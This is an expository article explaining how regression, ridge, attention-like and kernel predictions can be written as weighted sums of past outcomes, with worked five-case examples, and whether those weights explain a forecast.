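# Predictions as Weighted Sums of Past Outcomes, and Whether the Weights Explain Them

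## Predictions as weighted sums of past outcomes

Regression uses past cases to predict one quantity from others. For example, an economist might predict next quarter's inflation from interest rates and oil prices. The quantity being predicted is the outcome, usually written y, and the quantities used to predict it are the predictors, written x. Each past case is an earlier observation with its predictors and its outcome. In many kinds of regression, and in much of machine learning, every prediction can also be written as a weighted sum of the outcomes in the past cases. Some researchers hold that this weighted sum explains the prediction.

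Five past cases are enough to show the arithmetic. Their x values are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, and their outcomes are 10, 12, 13, 15 and 20. Ordinary least squares, the most common regression method, fits the straight line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the points. Here that line is y = 9.76 + 1.06x. For a new case at x = 8 it gives 9.76 + 8.48 = 18.24. The same number also comes straight from the five outcomes:

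(−0.04 × 10) + (0.04 × 12) + (0.12 × 13) + (0.20 × 15) + (0.68 × 20) = 18.24

The five multipliers are the weights for the prediction at x = 8. A prediction at x = 2 would have different weights. The formula for the weights, derived in the next section, uses only the x values, so changing an outcome doesn't change them. Each weight is therefore the amount the prediction would change if that outcome were 1 higher. If the outcome at x = 10 had been 21 instead of 20, the refitted line would have predicted 0.68 more at x = 8. The case at x = 1 has a negative weight, so a higher outcome there lowers the prediction, because raising the left end of the line makes it less steep.

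A past case's contribution is its weight times its outcome. One can instead multiply the weight by the outcome's distance from a reference, such as the mean outcome, which is 14 here.

| x | Outcome | Weight | Contribution | Contribution relative to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −0.04 | −0.40 | +0.16 |
| 2 | 12 | 0.04 | 0.48 | −0.08 |
| 3 | 13 | 0.12 | 1.56 | −0.12 |
| 4 | 15 | 0.20 | 3.00 | +0.20 |
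| 10 | 20 | 0.68 | 13.60 | +4.08 |
| Sum | | 1.00 | 18.24 | +4.24 |

Both columns are correct, but the case at x = 4 accounts for 3.00 of the prediction in one and 0.20 in the other, and the case at x = 1 changes sign. In *Dual Interpretation of Machine Learning Forecasts*, Goulet Coulombe, Göbel and Klieber (2024) make the fullest case for reading economic forecasts as weighted sums of past outcomes. They define a contribution as weight times outcome, but they first rescale every series to have a mean of zero, so their contributions are in effect relative to the mean. They point out that a period can carry a large weight and still hardly move the forecast if its outcome was close to average.

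A straight line is a strong assumption about how y depends on x. A nonparametric estimate assumes no fixed shape and relies on the cases near the new one. The simplest kind averages the outcomes of the nearest few cases. With two neighbours, the prediction at x = 8 is the average of 15 and 20, or 17.5, and the weights are 0, 0, 0, 0.5 and 0.5. People who price a house from recent sales of similar houses reason similarly. *Comparables XAI* (2026) gives a general formula for this approach, which multiplies each comparable case's value by its similarity to the case in question, adds up the results, and divides by the total similarity.

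That formula computes the estimate from chosen similarities, whereas in least squares the weights follow from the algebra of fitting the line. Goulet Coulombe (2025), in *Ordinary Least Squares as an Attention Mechanism*, nonetheless describes each least-squares prediction as a "similarity-weighted average of training outcomes", where training outcomes are the outcomes of past cases. He stresses that rewriting the predictions this way is mechanical and works for any dataset, whatever its distribution or size. The existence of the weights is therefore no evidence in favour of a model, since even a regression of inflation on random numbers has them.

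### Splitting a prediction by predictor or by past case

Most explanations of a prediction divide it among the predictors. In a linear regression, each predictor's share is its coefficient times its value. For the five-case line, x contributes 1.06 × 8 = 8.48, which is added to the constant 9.76. Models without coefficients need another rule, such as the popular Shapley value from cooperative game theory. The calculation starts from the average prediction, adds the predictors one at a time, and records how much the prediction changes at each step. A predictor's Shapley value is the average change when it is added, taken over all possible orders. With a single predictor there is only one order, so x receives the full 4.24 difference between the prediction and the mean. The split by past case divides the same 4.24 among the five cases and assigns 4.08 to the case at x = 10.

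*Obtaining Example-Based Explanations from Deep Neural Networks* (2025) defines two ways to break down a prediction. Feature attribution assigns each predictor a value, and these values add up to the prediction. In example attribution, the prediction is a weighted sum of past outcomes, with one weight for each past case. The paper recommends example attribution particularly when the predictors are hard to interpret.

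Feature attribution is far more common. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners with experience of explanation methods, and 24 of them had used it. The team also used a language model to sort 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine-learning conferences. About 2% dealt with attribution to data, a category wider than the weights discussed here. The 2% is a rough figure because the model's answers matched the team's on 88% of a sample of 25 questions.

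The argument for splitting a prediction by past case is strongest when there are many predictors and few past cases, as in macroeconomic forecasting. When Goulet Coulombe, Göbel and Klieber (2026) presented their method at the European Central Bank, they started with 245 US economic and financial series and added earlier values and moving averages of each, which gave 1,732 predictors. The sample covered only 252 quarters, from the second quarter of 1961 to the first quarter of 2024, and the forecasts for 2020 onwards relied on the 235 quarters up to the end of 2019. Splitting one of those forecasts by past case therefore gives 235 parts, compared with 1,732 if it is split by predictor.

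The weights are hard to interpret because the predictors are correlated, as well as because there are so many of them. A coefficient measures how the prediction changes when one predictor changes and all the others stay fixed, and the three economists ask what "ceteris paribus" could mean in a system of 150 cross-correlated variables. Their own predictors illustrate the problem. Suppose the model includes inflation in each of the last two quarters and the average of the two. Last quarter's inflation cannot rise while the other two predictors stay the same. The computer can still calculate a coefficient for it, but that coefficient describes a change that cannot happen.

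Forecasters can reduce the number of predictors by picking variables by hand, letting an algorithm select them, or compressing them into a few composite factors. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues are sceptical of all three. Selection assumes that only a few variables matter, which they consider doubtful for macroeconomic data, and composite factors are hard to interpret. The past cases need no such reduction. They also come in chronological order, so an analyst can plot their weights over time and label the peaks with events such as the second oil crisis or the 2008 recession.

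Most of this advantage depends on having a short, ordered history. The same paper concedes that its approach "leads nowhere" for large cross-sections, meaning data on many separate units at one time. A model fitted to 100,000 patients would yield up to 100,000 weights per prediction, in no particular order, and readers would have no shared memory of what happened to any given patient.

Shapley values can also divide credit among past cases instead of predictors. That requires fitting the model repeatedly on different subsets of the cases, including implausibly small ones, whereas the weights come from a single fit. The economists prefer the weights for this reason and because they find them easier to interpret. *LGB+* (Goulet Coulombe, 2026) splits predictions by case and by part of the model at once. It combines straight-line terms with decision trees and divides each past quarter's weight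 between the two.

### What "transparent" can mean

In a policy brief, Goulet Coulombe, Klieber and Göbel call lack of transparency a major obstacle to machine learning in central banks and write that the weights significantly help to overcome it. Whether they are right depends on what "transparency" means.

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) gives the standard account of the different senses of interpretability. Lipton found that papers routinely called models interpretable without defining the term, and that they used it for several distinct properties. One is simulatability, which means that a person can take the inputs and the parameters and work through every step of the calculation in reasonable time. A person could easily do this for the five-case line but not for a linear model with 1,732 predictors, and Lipton concludes that linear models are not intrinsically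 interpretable, despite their reputation.

Another property is decomposability, which means that each part of the model has an intuitive meaning. The slope of 1.06 is the increase in the outcome associated with one more unit of x. Lipton warns that such meanings are fragile. The association between vaccination and flu risk, for example, may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes indicators of old age, infancy or immune deficiency. He also describes algorithmic transparency, which concerns the fitting procedure. Training a linear model provably reaches a unique solution, but there was no comparable guarantee for deep networks at the time. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts its models by all three properties, and limits the depth of its decision trees so that a person can simulate them.

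Lipton contrasts all of this with post-hoc explanation, which justifies a prediction after the fact and may leave the mechanism obscure. In one of his examples, which resembles the weights, a researcher trains a neural network and then lists the past cases nearest to the new one in the network's internal representation, much as a doctor cites case studies to support a treatment. Those cases need not combine to give the network's prediction, whereas the five weights reproduce 18.24 exactly. The weights therefore fit neither of Lipton's categories neatly. They justify a single prediction, as a post-hoc explanation does, but for the fitted line they also restate the calculation completely. Lipton himself says the division is not absolute.

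A later paper, *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026), defines the terms differently. It reserves "interpretability" for understanding a model's structure and "explainability" for connecting that structure to knowledge of the subject. Either can be built in from the start or come from later analysis. In this usage, finding that a forecast puts a large weight on the second quarter of 1979 is interpretation. Recognising that quarter as the start of the second oil crisis, and judging whether an oil crisis is a sensible precedent, is explanation, which requires knowledge of economics that the weights don't contain.

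The debate also concerns faithfulness, the agreement between an explanation and what the model computes. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) argues that supporters of both transparent models and post-hoc methods have taken faithfulness for granted. An exact weighted sum seems faithful, at least with respect to the final number. However, Moshkovitz and colleagues regard faithfulness as usually necessary but rarely sufficient, since a correct explanation can still be useless to the person who receives it. Its usefulness also depends on who that person is. According to *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024), computer scientists typically ask how a model turns inputs into outputs, while scientists in other fields often want to know how its outputs bear on the phenomena they study.

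### The argument that the weights explain a prediction

Lipton's advice is that anyone who claims interpretability should fix a definition, and that a post-hoc explanation should come with evidence that it achieves its purpose. Applied to the weights, this means spelling out what has to be true for them to explain a prediction. The argument has four premises:

1. The prediction equals the weighted sum of the past outcomes.
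2. A past case's weight measures how similar that case is to the new one, by the standard of comparison built into the fitted model.
3. A past case's weight measures how much that case drives the prediction.
4. A person can take the weights in and use them.

If all four hold, someone who looks at the weights learns which past cases the prediction relies on, why it relies on them, and how heavily, and can use that knowledge.

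The proponents assert each premise somewhere, though not as a numbered argument. Goulet Coulombe derives the weighted sum for least squares and interprets its weights as similarities. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues speak of observations driving a forecast when they measure how concentrated the weights are. If the largest 5% of the weights make up half of the total in absolute value, they would say that 5% of the observations drive half of the forecast. The policy brief offers the weights to analysts as a way to explain forecasts to policymakers through historical analogies.

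The premises can fail separately, so the following sections test each one on its own. Algebra can settle whether the sum is exact, but a proof for the straight line does not automatically carry over to a neural network. Testing whether the weights reflect similarity requires a measure of similarity that is independent of the weights; otherwise the premise is true by definition. As for what drives a prediction, the weight of 0.68 is how much the prediction would rise if the outcome at x = 10 had been one unit higher, not how much it would change if that case had never been in the data. Testing whether people can use the weights requires experiments with people.

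## The weights in linear and ridge regression

The first premise holds exactly for a straight line fitted by least squares, and the proof also gives a formula for the weights. Suppose there are n past cases, where case i has predictor xᵢ and outcome yᵢ, and the averages are x̄ and ȳ. Sxx is the sum of the squared distances (xᵢ − x̄)². The least-squares line passes through (x̄, ȳ), and its slope is the sum of (xᵢ − x̄)yᵢ divided by Sxx, which is a weighted sum of the outcomes with weights (xᵢ − x̄)/Sxx. In the five-case example, x̄ is 4 and Sxx is 9 + 4 + 1 + 0 + 36 = 50. The weights are −0.06, −0.04, −0.02, 0 and 0.12, and applying them to the outcomes gives a slope of 1.06.

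The prediction at a new point x₀ is ȳ plus the slope times (x₀ − x̄). The average ȳ gives each outcome a weight of 1/n. Adding the slope's weights, multiplied by (x₀ − x̄), gives the weight of case i in the prediction:

wᵢ = 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)(xᵢ − x̄) / Sxx

For a prediction at x₀ = 3, the case at x = 1 has weight 0.20 + (−1)(−3)/50 = 0.26. The same formula gives the other weights.

| x | Outcome | Weight at x₀ = 3 | Weight at x₀ = 8 |
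|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.26 | −0.04 |
| 2 | 12 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 13 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 15 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.08 | 0.68 |
| Prediction | | 12.94 | 18.24 |

A past case gets more than an equal share of the weight when it lies on the same side of the mean as the new case, and less when it lies on the other side. The difference from an equal share grows as either case moves away from the mean. At x₀ = 3, the largest weight goes to the case at x = 1 rather than the case at x = 3, which counts against reading the weights as similarities.

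With several predictors the same steps need matrices. Let X be a table with one row per past case and one column per predictor, plus a column of ones for the constant, and let X′ be the same table with rows and columns swapped. The coefficients b that minimise the squared errors solve the equation X′Xb = X′y. If X′X has an inverse, then b = (X′X)⁻¹X′y. The prediction for a new case, whose own row is x₀′, is

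x₀′b = x₀′(X′X)⁻¹X′y

The terms to the left of y multiply out to a row of n weights, w = x₀′(X′X)⁻¹X′. For the five cases, X′X has the rows (5, 20) and (20, 130), and its inverse has the rows (0.52, −0.08) and (−0.08, 0.02). A new case at x = 8 has the row (1, 8), and multiplying it by the inverse gives (−0.12, 0.08). The weight of case i is therefore −0.12 + 0.08xᵢ, which is −0.04 at x = 1 and 0.68 at x = 10, as in the table.

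The formula for w does not include the outcomes. Statisticians call an estimator with this property a linear smoother. Chattopadhyay and Zubizarreta (2021), in *On the implied weights of linear regression for causal inference*, point out that researchers estimating the effect of a treatment can therefore compute and inspect the weights before they look at any outcomes, which makes it harder to pick a model because of the answer it gives.

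### Why the weights sum to one

The proof takes one line. Multiply the weights by X, and the matrices cancel:

wX = x₀′(X′X)⁻¹X′X = x₀′

This holds for each column of X separately. The first column contains only ones, and the first entry of x₀ is also one, so the weights sum to one. Each other column holds a predictor, so the weighted average of that predictor over the past cases equals its value in the new case. In the example, the new case has a predictor value of 8, and the weighted average of the past values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 is also 8.

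The proof holds however much the new case differs from the past ones. At x₀ = 100 the weights are −5.56, −3.64, −1.72, 0.20 and 11.72, and they still sum to one. Chattopadhyay and Zubizarreta state the result for every possible value of the predictors, so the sum cannot vary in a linear model with an intercept. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues are less precise in their 2024 paper, where they call the sum "forecast leverage" and write that in linear models it is exactly one for the past cases but can vary for new ones. Their own results agree with the proof. They list the sum for three inflation forecasts, including one for the third quarter of 2020, just after the pandemic had produced economic data unlike anything in the sample. The sum is 1.00 all three times for ridge regression and for a regression on recent inflation and a few composite factors. Their neural network's weights for the 2020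 forecast sum to 3.18.

The weights sum to one because the line has an intercept. A line through the origin has the weights x₀xᵢ/Σxᵢ², which for the five cases sum to 1.23 at x₀ = 8 and to 0.46 at x₀ = 3. Centring the data can also hide the result. If a program subtracts each series' average and then fits a line without a constant, the weights on the centred outcomes sum to zero. At x₀ = 8 they are −0.24, −0.16, −0.08, 0 and 0.48. Restoring the average outcome adds 0.20 to each weight, so they sum to one again.

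Many sets of weights sum to one and reproduce the new case's predictors. For example, a line through just the two neighbouring cases, at x = 4 and x = 10, gives them weights of 1/3 and 2/3 at x₀ = 8, which meet both conditions. Chattopadhyay and Zubizarreta prove that the least-squares weights have the smallest variance of all such sets, or equivalently the smallest sum of squares. *One-Step weighting to generalize and transport treatment effect estimates* (2022) uses this result to show that a method designed to find the most even weights can produce exactly the regression weights. In the example, the sum of squares is 0.52 for least squares and 0.56 for the two neighbours. If the outcomes contain independent random errors of equal variance, the variance of the prediction is proportional to this sum.

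Some weights may be negative even when they sum to one, so a prediction is not always an ordinary average and can fall outside the range of the past outcomes. For example, the line's value at x = 10 is 20.36, higher than any of the five outcomes. In the factor regression's forecast for the third quarter of 2020, the negative weights added up to −18.78, so the positive ones must have added up to 19.78.

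### The hat matrix and leverage

The fitted line also has a value at each past case's own x. Statisticians call it the fitted value and write it ŷ, pronounced "y-hat". Using each past case in turn as the new case gives n rows of weights, which together form the matrix H = X(X′X)⁻¹X′, and the fitted values are ŷ = Hy. The statistician John Tukey named H the hat matrix because it turns y into ŷ. Hoaglin and Welsch (1978), in *The Hat Matrix in Regression and ANOVA*, credit him with showing them the technique about ten years earlier, and recommend it for finding unusual data points. For the five cases it is:

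| Fitted value at | x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 3 | x = 4 | x = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.20 | −0.16 |
| x = 2 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.20 | −0.04 |
| x = 3 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| x = 4 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| x = 10 | −0.16 | −0.04 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.92 |

The numbers on the diagonal, from 0.38 to 0.92, are the leverages. A case's leverage is the weight of its outcome in its own fitted value. If the outcome at x = 10 were 30 instead of 20, the line's value there would rise by 9.2. A change in the outcome at x = 4 would move the fitted value there by only a fifth as much as the outcome changed.

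Fitting a line to points that already lie on a line changes nothing, so applying H twice is the same as applying it once. Each leverage therefore equals the sum of the squares of the weights in its row. For the last row, 0.0256 + 0.0016 + 0.0064 + 0.04 + 0.8464 = 0.92. Because this sum includes the leverage's own square, a leverage is always at least as large as its square and so must lie between 0 and 1. If a leverage is exactly 1, the other weights in its row are all zero, and the model reproduces that case's outcome whatever it is.

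The leverages also add up to the number of coefficients, p, which is 2 for a line with a constant, so their average is p/n, or 0.4 here. Hoaglin and Welsch suggest looking closely at any case whose leverage is more than twice the average. Of the five cases, only the one at x = 10 exceeds this threshold of 0.8, with a leverage of 0.92.

With one predictor, a plot is enough to show that x = 10 stands apart. The hat matrix is more useful with several predictors, where a case can have an unusual combination of values without being extreme on any one of them. Hoaglin and Welsch give an example in which they predict the strength of ten wooden beams from specific gravity and moisture content. The denser beams in the sample tend to be drier. Beam 4 is fairly light and also dry, so it lies away from the band formed by the others, though neither of its values is the most extreme. Its leverage is 0.604,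 the highest of the ten and just above the threshold of 0.6. Beam 4 has a weight of −0.274 in the fitted value for beam 1, which lies on the other side of the band.

Goulet Coulombe points out that when an economist regresses inflation on its own previous value, the fitted value for any quarter is a weighted sum of outcomes from the whole sample, including later ones, with weights given by the hat matrix. Later outcomes enter the sum because the coefficient is estimated from all the data, even though the only predictor is the previous value. Forecasters therefore judge a model by its predictions for periods after its sample ends, such as a forecast for 2020 from data up to 2019.

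### Ridge regression in two forms

The least-squares formula breaks down when predictors outnumber past cases, as in the forecasts from 1,732 predictors and 235 quarters. X′X then has no inverse, and infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the past outcomes equally well. Ridge regression picks one set by minimising the squared errors plus a penalty, λ times the sum of the squared coefficients. The solution differs from least squares only by the addition of λ to the diagonal of X′X:

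b = (X′X + λI)⁻¹X′y

Here I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The same coefficients have a second formula:

b = X′(XX′ + λI)⁻¹y

The two formulas are equal because X′(XX′ + λI) and (X′X + λI)X′ both multiply out to X′XX′ + λX′. Multiplying both expressions by (X′X + λI)⁻¹ on the left and (XX′ + λI)⁻¹ on the right then gives the equality of the formulas. The first formula inverts a matrix with a row for each predictor, and the second inverts a matrix with a row for each past case. For the inflation forecasts, the second formula therefore inverts a 235 by 235 matrix instead of a 1,732 by 1,732 matrix.

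Saunders, Gammerman and Vovk (1998), in *Ridge Regression Learning Algorithm in Dual Variables*, derived the second form differently and noted that statisticians already knew it. They treated the error on each past case as an unknown and attached a multiplier to it. At the solution, each multiplier is proportional to the case's residual, the gap between its outcome and its fitted value. A ridge prediction can therefore also be written exactly as a sum over past cases, where each case contributes its inner product with the new case times its residual, divided by λ. (An inner product multiplies two cases' values predictor by predictor and adds up the results.) This sum gives the same prediction as adding up the weights times outcomes, but its terms are different.

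To get weights on the outcomes, one attaches the inverse to the new case instead:

w = x₀′X′(XX′ + λI)⁻¹

Goulet Coulombe and colleagues call the two factors "plain proximities" and a "proximity denominator". The first, x₀′X′, lists the inner product of the new case with each past case. The matrix XX′ contains the inner products of all pairs of past cases, and multiplying by the inverse corrects the list for how close the past cases are to one another.

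An example with two identical past cases shows why a correction is needed. Suppose the data are centred, λ is 1, there is one predictor, and the new case has the value 2. If a single past case also has the value 2, its inner product with the new case is 4 and its weight is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.80. If a second past case with the value 2 is added, each has the weight 4/(8 + 1) = 0.44, and the total is 0.89. Without the correction, the duplicate would have doubled the total to 1.60. Likewise, an economist who adds a quarter that closely resembles one already in the sample can expect the two to largely split the weight the first one had.

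With a single past case x₁ the whole formula reduces to

w = ⟨x₀, x₁⟩ / (⟨x₁, x₁⟩ + λ)

where the angle brackets denote an inner product. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues use this case to build intuition. With no penalty, a past case identical to the new one has a weight of 1, and an exact opposite, x₁ = −x₀, has a weight of −1. If the two have nothing in common, in the sense that their inner product is zero, the weight is zero. The formula also depends on size. If x₁ is 2 and x₀ is 6, the weight is 12/4 = 3, although the two cases are further apart than two cases at 2. The three economists observe that this may happen when a model fitted to data from before 2020 has to forecast in 2020. They describe such a weight as a mixture of proximity and extrapolation.

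The penalty pulls the weights towards equality. For one predictor and a constant, the ridge weights are the same as the least-squares weights except that Sxx + λ replaces Sxx. This assumes that the penalty leaves the constant alone, which is the usual practice and which keeps the sum of the weights at one. At x₀ = 8 the five cases have these weights:

| x | λ = 0 | λ = 50 | λ = 150 | λ very large |
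|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.04 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| Prediction | 18.24 | 16.12 | 15.06 | 14.00 |

At λ = 50 the slope is half the least-squares slope, and the negative weight has disappeared. As λ grows without limit, the prediction approaches the average outcome.

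With several predictors, the ridge penalty shrinks some parts of the weights more than others. Any set of predictors can be rewritten as uncorrelated combinations called principal components. If a component's squared values add up to s over the past cases, ridge multiplies its part of each weight by s/(s + λ). With λ = 10, ridge keeps 91% of the part from a component with s = 100 and 9% of the part from one with s = 1. The weights therefore depend mostly on the ways in which past cases differed a lot. Regression on a few principal components instead keeps the largest components in full and drops the rest.

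Least squares can also be written as b = X′(XX′)⁺y. The plus sign stands for the pseudoinverse, a substitute for the inverse that exists for every matrix. It is needed here because XX′ has no inverse whenever there are more past cases than coefficients, as in the five-case example. Replacing the inner products with other measures of closeness leads to kernel methods.

### Least squares as attention

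Least squares gives past case i the weight x₀′(X′X)⁻¹xᵢ, where x₀ is the new case. Goulet Coulombe factors (X′X)⁻¹ into a matrix W times its own transpose, which makes the weight the inner product of W′x₀ and W′xᵢ. Least squares therefore maps every case into a new space and takes ordinary inner products there. His choice of W rotates the predictors into principal components and divides each component by the square root of s, its sum of squares over the past cases. Without this rescaling, two highly correlated predictors would count the same information twice.

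In the five-case example, centring x makes the constant and the predictor uncorrelated. The squared values of the constant sum to 5, and those of the centred predictor sum to 50. In the rescaled space, the new case at x = 8 therefore has coordinates (1/√5, 4/√50). The past cases at x = 10 and x = 1 have coordinates (1/√5, 6/√50) and (1/√5, −3/√50). The new case's inner product is 1/5 + 24/50 = 0.68 with the first and 1/5 − 12/50 = −0.04 with the second. Rotating the space would change the coordinates but not the inner products.

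The least-squares prediction has the same form as attention, the operation that transformers use to combine information from different parts of a text. Transformers are the neural networks behind large language models. In attention, learned matrices turn each part of the text into a query, a key and a value. The inner product of one part's query with another part's key gives a score. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. The output is the weighted sum of the values. If the new case provides the query, the past cases provide the keys, the past outcomes are the values, W produces both queries and keys, and softmax is left out, then the output is x₀′WW′X′y, which is the least-squares prediction. Goulet Coulombe calls this a restricted attention module.

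Leaving out softmax is a substantial restriction, because softmax rules out negative weights. Softmax turns the five scores −0.04, 0.04, 0.12, 0.20 and 0.68 into the weights 0.15, 0.16, 0.18, 0.19 and 0.31, which give a prediction of 14.95 instead of 18.24. A trained module with softmax would have different scores, but its prediction could not leave the range of the past outcomes.

The exact equality with least squares also depends on building the inverse matrix, (X′X)⁻¹, into W. Computer scientists use a variant of attention called linear attention, which takes less compute and also leaves out softmax. *Test-time regression* (2025) derives it from least squares by dropping the inverse, and concludes that it is a crude memory because it ignores the correlations among the keys. It matches least squares only when the keys are orthonormal, meaning that each has length one and each pair has an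 inner product of zero. For the five cases, using the raw rows (1, x) without the inverse would give the weights 9, 17, 25, 33 and 81 and a prediction of 2,734. *Switching Linear Attention* (2026) likewise describes linear attention as a linear regression with an approximation in place of the inverse, and softmax attention as a kernel method.

Goulet Coulombe claims the identity only for one restricted module. Stacking linear modules adds nothing, because a sequence of linear steps is itself one linear step. A real transformer has nonlinear layers between its attention modules, so later modules no longer work on the original predictors. The regression interpretation then applies to each module separately, given the representation it receives. He states that he does not claim language models perform least squares.

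He also replaced the attention step in a transformer for tabular data with an explicit regression. The new model did slightly better on all eight datasets he tried, though six of the margins were within the variation between random seeds. His regression used squares and products of the transformer's internal features, and removing these hurt accuracy more than any other change. The experiment is therefore better evidence that those extra terms help than that attention resembles plain least squares.

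### When the weights are unique

An explanation based on weights would be arbitrary if other weights gave the same prediction, and for any one set of outcomes, infinitely many other sets of weights do. In the five-case example, adding 0.04 to the weight at x = 1, subtracting 0.12 at x = 2 and adding 0.08 at x = 3 gives weights of 0, −0.08, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.68. These still sum to one and give the same prediction, 18.24, but the negative weight is now at x = 2 instead of x = 1.

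The two sets of weights can give different predictions when an outcome changes. If the outcome at x = 2 were 13 instead of 12, refitting the line would give 18.28 at x = 8. The original weights also give 18.28, but the altered ones give 18.16. Only one set of weights matches the refitted model's prediction for every possible set of outcomes. To prove this, we can set one past outcome to 1 and all the others to 0. The weighted sum then equals that case's weight, so the weight must be whatever the fitted model predicts for those outcomes. Repeating this for each past case determines all the weights. The same proof works for ridge regression with a fixed λ.

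Goulet Coulombe applies the same requirement to the matrix that compares cases. For one set of outcomes, many matrices in place of (X′X)⁻¹ give the same least-squares fit, including some that compare cases along only one direction. If no predictor is an exact combination of the others, (X′X)⁻¹ is the only matrix that gives the least-squares fit for every set of outcomes. The argument for the requirement is that a measure of how past cases compare should not depend on which outcome the analyst is predicting.

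The uniqueness proof assumes that the rule for computing the weights, including λ, stays the same when the outcomes change. This convention is called fixed structure. In practice, forecasters often choose λ by cross-validation, trying several values and keeping the one that best predicts outcomes left out of the fit. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues do this for their ridge forecasts. A different outcome could then lead to a different λ and change every weight. Knaus (2024), in *Treatment Effect Estimators as Weighted Outcomes*, therefore classifies the weights of ridge regression with a tuned penalty as adaptive, meaning that they may depend on the outcomes. The weighted sum is still exact at the chosen λ, but the weight of 0.44 at λ = 50 is the effect of one more unit of outcome on the prediction only if λ stays at 50.

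Forecasts that use earlier values of the outcome as predictors raise a similar difficulty, even in ordinary least squares. Last quarter's inflation is the outcome of one past case and a predictor in the next, so changing it alters X as well as y. The weights can be read as effects only if the figure changes as an outcome but stays fixed as a predictor.

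## The weights in nearest-neighbour and kernel estimates

Nearest-neighbour and kernel estimates use a measure of similarity instead of a fitted line. The analyst chooses how to measure the similarity between two cases, then predicts with an average of past outcomes that gives more similar cases more weight. The first premise therefore holds by definition, and so does the second for anyone who accepts the chosen measure.

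With k nearest neighbours, the k closest past cases each have a weight of 1/k. At x = 8 the prediction falls from 20 with one neighbour to 17.5 with two, 16 with three and 14 with all five. A larger k averages out more of the random error in the outcomes but also includes cases that are less like the new one.

These predictions can jump when the new case's x value changes slightly. With two neighbours, the prediction for a new case just below x = 6.5 is 14, based on the cases at x = 3 and x = 4. Just above 6.5, the case at x = 10 replaces the one at x = 3, and the prediction becomes 17.5. Breheny, in *Local regression I*, considers these jumps a disadvantage of the method and turns to weights that decrease smoothly with distance.

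### The kernel average

The standard smooth version is the Nadaraya-Watson estimate, which Nadaraya studied in *On Estimating Regression* (1964) and Watson proposed independently in the same year. It uses a kernel K, a function that is largest at zero and falls as distance grows, and a bandwidth h, which sets how quickly it falls. The weight of case i is its kernel value divided by the total:

wᵢ = K((xᵢ − x₀)/h) / Σⱼ K((xⱼ − x₀)/h)

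The Gaussian kernel is K(u) = exp(−u²/2). With h = 2 and a new case at x₀ = 3, the distances to the five cases are 2, 1, 0, 1 and 7. Applying the kernel to each distance divided by h gives similarities of 0.607, 0.882, 1, 0.882 and 0.002, which add up to 3.374. Each case's weight is its similarity divided by this total.

| x | Outcome | Weight at x₀ = 3 | Weight at x₀ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.180 | 0.003 |
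| 2 | 12 | 0.262 | 0.014 |
| 3 | 13 | 0.296 | 0.055 |
| 4 | 15 | 0.262 | 0.169 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.001 | 0.759 |
| Prediction | | 12.73 | 18.63 |

At x₀ = 3 the case at x = 3 now has the largest weight, whereas least squares gives the most weight to the case at x = 1. Because the weights are all positive and sum to one, the prediction always lies within the range of the past outcomes.

A Gaussian kernel gives every past case a positive weight, whereas the Epanechnikov kernel is 1 − u² up to a distance of one bandwidth and zero beyond it. With h = 5 and x₀ = 8, the Epanechnikov kernel gives the cases at x = 4 and x = 10 weights of 0.30 and 0.70, and the other three weights of zero. If no past case lies within one bandwidth, the formula divides zero by zero and gives no prediction.

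### Bandwidth, bias and variance

A wider bandwidth spreads the weight over more cases. At x₀ = 8 the Gaussian kernel gives:

| x | h = 1 | h = 2 | h = 5 | h very large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000 | 0.003 | 0.120 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.000 | 0.014 | 0.156 | 0.200 |
| 3 | 0.000 | 0.055 | 0.195 | 0.200 |
| 4 | 0.002 | 0.169 | 0.233 | 0.200 |
| 10 | 0.998 | 0.759 | 0.296 | 0.200 |
| Prediction | 19.99 | 18.63 | 15.02 | 14.00 |
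| Weighted average of x | 9.98 | 8.46 | 4.91 | 4.00 |
| Sum of squared weights | 0.995 | 0.608 | 0.219 | 0.200 |
| Effective neighbours | 1.0 | 1.6 | 4.6 | 5.0 |

Hastie and Loader (1993), in *Local Regression*, show how the bias and variance of the estimate depend on the weights. If the true relation is a straight line with slope b, the prediction equals, on average, the line's value at the weighted average of the past x values rather than at x₀ = 8. With h = 5 that weighted average is 4.91, so the prediction is too low by 3.09b on average. A narrow bandwidth would nearly remove this bias if there were many past cases near x = 8. Here the closest case is two units away, and with h = 1 the prediction is too high by 1.98b on average.

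As in least squares, the variance of the prediction is proportional to the sum of the squared weights, which falls steadily as the bandwidth grows. In *Why do Random Forests Work?*, Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2024) use this sum to calculate an effective number of neighbours, which for a single prediction is one divided by the sum. With k nearest neighbours, the sum is k × 1/k² = 1/k, so the effective number is k. The kernel average with h = 2 has 1.6 effective neighbours at x₀ = 8 and 3.9 at x₀ = 3, where past cases are closer together.

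Curth and colleagues restrict this interpretation to weights that are non-negative and sum to one. Without this restriction, the least-squares weights at x = 100, whose squares sum to 184.52, would count as 0.005 neighbours. Even where the measure applies, it describes only how evenly the weight is distributed. Five very similar cases and five very dissimilar ones both count as five neighbours if their weights are equal.

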